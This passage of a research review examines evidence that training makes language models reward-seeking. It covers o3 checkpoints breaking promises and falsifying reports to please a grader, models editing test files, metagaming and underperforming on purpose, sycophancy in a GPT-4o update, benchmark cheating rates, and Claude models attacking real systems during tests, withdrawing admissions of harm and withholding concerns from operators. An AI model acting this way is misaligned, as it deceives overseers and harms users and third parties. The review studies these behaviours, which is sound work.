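For one copy of each checkpoint, the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

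| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |

On the scale used for coding style, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second task, which tested whether the model would falsify a regulatory report.

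The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. It had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers trained it on any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion did not make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior greatly, and it kept its promise even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done.

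The documents described situations much like the test, in which a constraint blocks a task and an agent must either secretly break the constraint or admit failure. This similarity probably made the planted belief easier to recall than it would be in an unfamiliar situation, but it doesn't explain why the two checkpoints responded so differently, since both learned from the same kind of documents.

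### Models that learned to cheat

The o3 results compare checkpoints from a single run, so they can't show which part of the training increased reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models that help narrow this down. It rewarded copies of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, whenever their code passed automated tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of doing the task as intended. Exploiting flaws in the grading like this is called reward hacking.

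Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both models and to the originals. On short Python problems, swapping the preferences shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's use of comprehensions in the grader's favour by an average of 33 points. The average was 86 points for the copy that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the average was 2 points for the original and 15 for the copy. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned more openly about reward.

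The invented documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning only to edit those files would not explain why a model changed how it wrote lists, so the training must have had a broader effect. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding a model through a flawed grader makes it more responsive to graders in general. It is weaker evidence about well-designed graders, because these models earned reward by doing something their developers would not have wanted.

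The small effect in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which a model from another company may not connect with its own training.

### What models write about their graders

The o3 checkpoints also wrote more about how their work would be judged as training went on. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies this in the same run. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task as described. For example, a model asked to repair a program is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will run afterwards, even though the prompt never mentions any.

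Metagaming increased on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on those tests but stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. The model was therefore paying more attention to how its work would be judged even when it didn't suspect a safety test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose steadily on the task about falsifying reports, where reasoning length barely changed.

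The model's incentives also affected its reasoning about being evaluated. In one test, this reasoning increased over training when the prompt said that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above a certain threshold, which gave it a reason to underperform. It did not increase when scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment.

Some of this reasoning was hard to recognise because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers found these terms only through extensive reading, and a search for words like "grader" would have missed them.

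*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a smaller test in which a hint about reward conflicts with the user's instruction to give a certain kind of number. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled "cost" or "loss", which are normally minimized. It could decode a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. When the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user, the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

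This comes closer to reading an evaluator than the experiments with planted beliefs do, because the model had to work out what the hint implied. But the hint still revealed the answer to any model that could interpret it. A model that reasons more about graders doesn't necessarily reason more accurately about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya count a model as metagaming even when it is wrong about how its work will be judged, and they give an example in which the late checkpoint failed to recognise that a question was part of its developers' oversight.

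### Following a grader without understanding it

The results for o3 and the reward-hacking models are evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to an evaluator, but much weaker evidence that it makes the model better at inferring what the evaluator wants. Each copy was given documents stating what the grader rewarded, so it didn't have to infer this, and the researchers didn't test whether later checkpoints were better at predicting a real grader's preferences.

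In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the writer nostalgebraist draws a related distinction between reflexes that training has rewarded and the flexible pursuit of reward. Many annoying habits of current models look like reflexes. A model trying to please its judge would drop a habit that the user clearly disliked, but these habits persist even when the model acknowledges the dislike.

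The coding experiments count against the simplest kind of reflex, because a fixed habit of writing comprehensions could not make two copies of the same model move in opposite directions. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. But a model could do this by learning a fairly simple rule, such as "use whatever style a grader is known to reward". Following that rule requires no more insight than the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment needed to treat users differently according to their favourite colour.

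Participants in psychology experiments often guess what the researcher is looking for and adjust their behaviour to fit, an effect known as demand characteristics. *Demand characteristics*, a 2026 post, argues that something similar could happen during training and produce reward-seeking. But these participants have to form their own theory of the experiment, whereas the copies in Højmark and colleagues' experiments already had one from the documents.

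A modified version of the experiment could test how well models infer a grader's preference that they haven't been told. The documents would contain many examples of code with the scores it received, and the model would have to work out the rule. If later checkpoints followed the rule more closely, the researchers could ask all the checkpoints to predict scores for new examples. Better predictions from the later checkpoints would indicate a gain in skill, but if all the checkpoints predicted equally well, that would suggest the later ones were just more inclined to use what they knew.

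The grader in these experiments was also automated. The run that made o3 more responsive to the grader did not make it comparably more responsive to users. This fits the prediction that training most affects how a model treats the kind of evaluator it trained with, at least for disposition. It gives little reason to expect that practice with automated graders makes a model more attentive to people.

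In a case closer to human approval, Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic biases in the reward models used for RLHF and to hide that it was doing so. It later made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B, which also tried to get high scores from reward models in situations unlike its training and hid this aim during automated tests. Anthropic created the behaviour deliberately, so the results show that a model can have such an aim, but not that ordinary preference training produces one.

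Højmark and colleagues' method could address that question if the documents described paid raters' preferences and the researchers compared checkpoints from before and after preference training. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the method could be used to study sycophancy, but the team has not explored this.

Most of the coding tasks were short, and the evidence of an increase during ordinary training comes from only one run. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a negative result, such as vigji's with Olmo 3, could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't adopt the planted beliefs.

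### Whether safety training reverses the trend

The o3 that OpenAI released had been through safety training, unlike the checkpoints in these experiments. In the toy test with conflicting hints, the released model followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's comparison of the same two models gave mixed results. The table shows how often each model reasoned about feedback or oversight, and how often it misbehaved where they give a figure:

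| Task | Measure | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a report | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| | Misbehaviour | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | Metagaming | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Reason to underperform | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| | Misbehaviour | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The large fall on the first task could mean that the model learned to be honest for its own sake, or that it learned what graders of such tasks want and stopped writing about the graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which. Reasoning about oversight hardly fell on one of the other two tasks and more than doubled on the other, so safety training didn't remove it everywhere.

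As a reader pointed out in the forum discussion, the original gpt-oss-120b still favoured the grader even though OpenAI had given it safety training before release. Nobody has published results from the same model just before and just after safety training, so this preference might have been stronger before that training.

Applying the document-based method to the released o3 would be a more direct test, because it measures the model's behaviour rather than what the model writes about graders. If safety training had changed the model's priorities, the gap in the grader's favour should shrink for coding style as well as for honesty. If it had only taught the model that graders reward honesty, the model might behave well in ordinary tests but still break its promises after invented documents taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task.

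## Reports on deployed and commercial models

Outsiders rarely get the access to a commercial model that Højmark and colleagues had to o3. They usually rely on what the developer publishes, tests of the finished model, and accounts of failures. But these sources cover stronger models than most controlled studies do, including some with millions of users.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The rollout ran from April 24 to 25. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the problem. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version,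 which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including more recent data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

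Changing only the weights of the reward signals can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal favours candour over flattery by 0.5 points, while users' ratings favour flattery by 1 point. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, candour leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. If they make up 40%, flattery leads by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points, and training would make flattery more common. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real weights.

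The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

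Little in this account suggests that the model had become better at reading individual users. OpenAI described the update as an adjustment to the model's default personality, which applies to everyone. A model can validate both doubt and anger by endorsing whatever emotion a message expresses, which requires recognising the emotion but not predicting whether that particular user would reward the endorsement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that sycophancy includes tailoring responses to exploit evaluators' quirks. The update fits that description if a liking for agreement, which many users share, counts as a quirk.

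Memory could be an exception, because it gives the model information about one person. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. The ratings also came from the people who had written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect training on such ratings to encourage attention to the user. OpenAI could have tested for this attention by submitting the same poem from users who had rewarded praise and users who had rewarded criticism, but it has not published such a comparison.

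### A model tuned for public votes

In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's high ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by user votes. The version that had reached second place was experimental and differed from the model Meta released for download. LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. The released model entered the ranking in 32nd place.

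The model had no lasting relationship with the voters and no information about them beyond their messages. Its answers tended to be long and enthusiastic, with many emojis. This looks like a style that appeals to the average voter, much like the generally persuasive style that Wen and colleagues' models may have learned.

Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Choosing among finished models by their votes is more like Belyaev's selection of foxes than gradient training is. It also favors variants that scored well by luck. If 27 equally good variants each had a random error of about 10 rating points, the highest score would typically be about 20 points too high. The difference between second and 32nd place is probably much too large to be explained by this kind of luck. But without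 Meta's training details, outsiders can't tell how much of it came from preference training and how much from other differences between the versions.

### Remarks about graders

Developers have begun to report that their models speculate about how their work will be graded, as the o3 checkpoints increasingly did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports this tendency and signs of evaluation awareness, and describes the effects on behaviour as modest but the trends as worth watching. It also gives preliminary evidence that the model was sometimes aware of a grader without mentioning one.

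*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the constraint. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check. In another 15.5%, it guessed at the answer key. In one example, it decided that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the key probably listed 6.

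That example clearly shows a model inferring what a grader rewards and acting on it. It also resembles the "human simulator" in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which answers as its judges would. But the search flagged only 1.7% to 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training, so these two kinds of argument appeared in roughly 1% to 2% of all episodes. The flagged share fell during the training of two Claude models and stayed about the same in three others. This gives no sign that training strengthened the habit, although the search could find only written reasoning that led a model to break a constraint.

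### How much cheating rates differ

Leading models differ greatly in how often they cheat, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the related GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These differences suggest that training with automated graders does not inevitably teach models to cheat, since all the leading models should then cheat often.

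Models from one company can differ almost as much. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a company's general approach to training doesn't determine the rate. Evidently, a very capable model need not cheat often, at least on these tasks. It's unclear from these rates why some models cheat more than others, because the models also vary in size, age and undisclosed details of their training.

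In a better comparison, Anthropic gave models a simulated task that they could not complete honestly but could complete by attacking an outside company. Eight of its ordinary models never attacked the company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This supports the view that what training rewards matters more than whether it uses reinforcement learning.

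Gray Swan's rates are a poor measure of how well models read their evaluators. The benchmark counts tampering with a scoring program, which requires some knowledge of how the work will be scored. But Faisal also describes an agent that was asked to free up storage and deleted a large file another team was using. An agent could do that out of carelessness, without knowing about any grader.

A low cheating rate is ambiguous too, because a model that recognised the test and knew what the testers wanted would rarely cheat. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, but a model may still notice that a scenario is artificial.

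The kind of task also matters. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in British government cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The UK AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because the model that searched for cheating may have missed some. A model's score on Gray Swan's everyday tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves when the task is to break into something.

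### Models that misjudged where they were

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise because it believed it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too confident, since it had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

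The most serious case involved Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged a sign that the system was real after 1% of its actions. After 72%, it described the result as part of the simulation, and after the rest it didn't address whether the system was real.

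Mythos 5 could therefore recognise much of the evidence but hardly used it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this gap, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. It would also help to know how often the copies would call a simulated result real.

Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 environments were simulations. Evidence that was 100 times as likely to appear in a real system as in a simulation would then raise the probability that the system was real to only about 9%. A model trained this way would identify nearly every test correctly by assuming it was in one, but it would make the same assumption in real use, where people could get hurt. Frequent remarks about being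 tested are therefore weak evidence that a model can tell tests from ordinary use.

Even a 9% chance of harming someone would be a reason to stop. But when Mythos 5 admitted that real harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In another experiment, stronger evidence raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet always stopped the original plan. The model failed partly because of its disposition, since it often carried on even after it read the situation better.

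The models in the other incidents behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. An early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated and mostly took the systems it attacked to be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped much later when it recognised a company's name.

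One result does hint that a model can be sensitive to its audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic considers the effect small but thinks the model may have been withholding concerns from people. A model can apparently adjust its answers to suit whoever will read them, even when it badly misjudges its situation.

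### Comparisons without a control

Anthropic's newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In the safety tests of harmful requests, models that suspected a test were usually more cautious, but here suspicion seems to have made harmful actions more likely. This may be because models take a hacking exercise as permission to attack, whereas they take a harmful request as a test of restraint.

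A separate British test raised the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This time the testers had enabled internet access on purpose. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers were unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. The cause could be improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

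Collecting more incidents would not settle such disagreements. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, 328 of them labelled as sycophancy. People are more likely to post about an agent that deletes their files than about one that works as intended. The collection also doesn't count sessions where nothing went wrong, so it can't show how common any behaviour is or which kind of training caused it.

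Developers can make better comparisons because they can train two versions of the same model. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that taught it to respect limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. It trained the other without these tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic expected users to prefer it and released it. Expected approval thus influenced which version Anthropic released, as it had influenced the release of GPT-4o.

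Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. It later took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of those tasks. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale, where 1 is the least biased reasoning and 10 the most, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models came from the same checkpoint, so the difference mostly reflects the later training. But the scale measures how readily a model explains away inconvenient evidence, and Anthropic has not published a similar comparison of how well the two models predict what their evaluators want.
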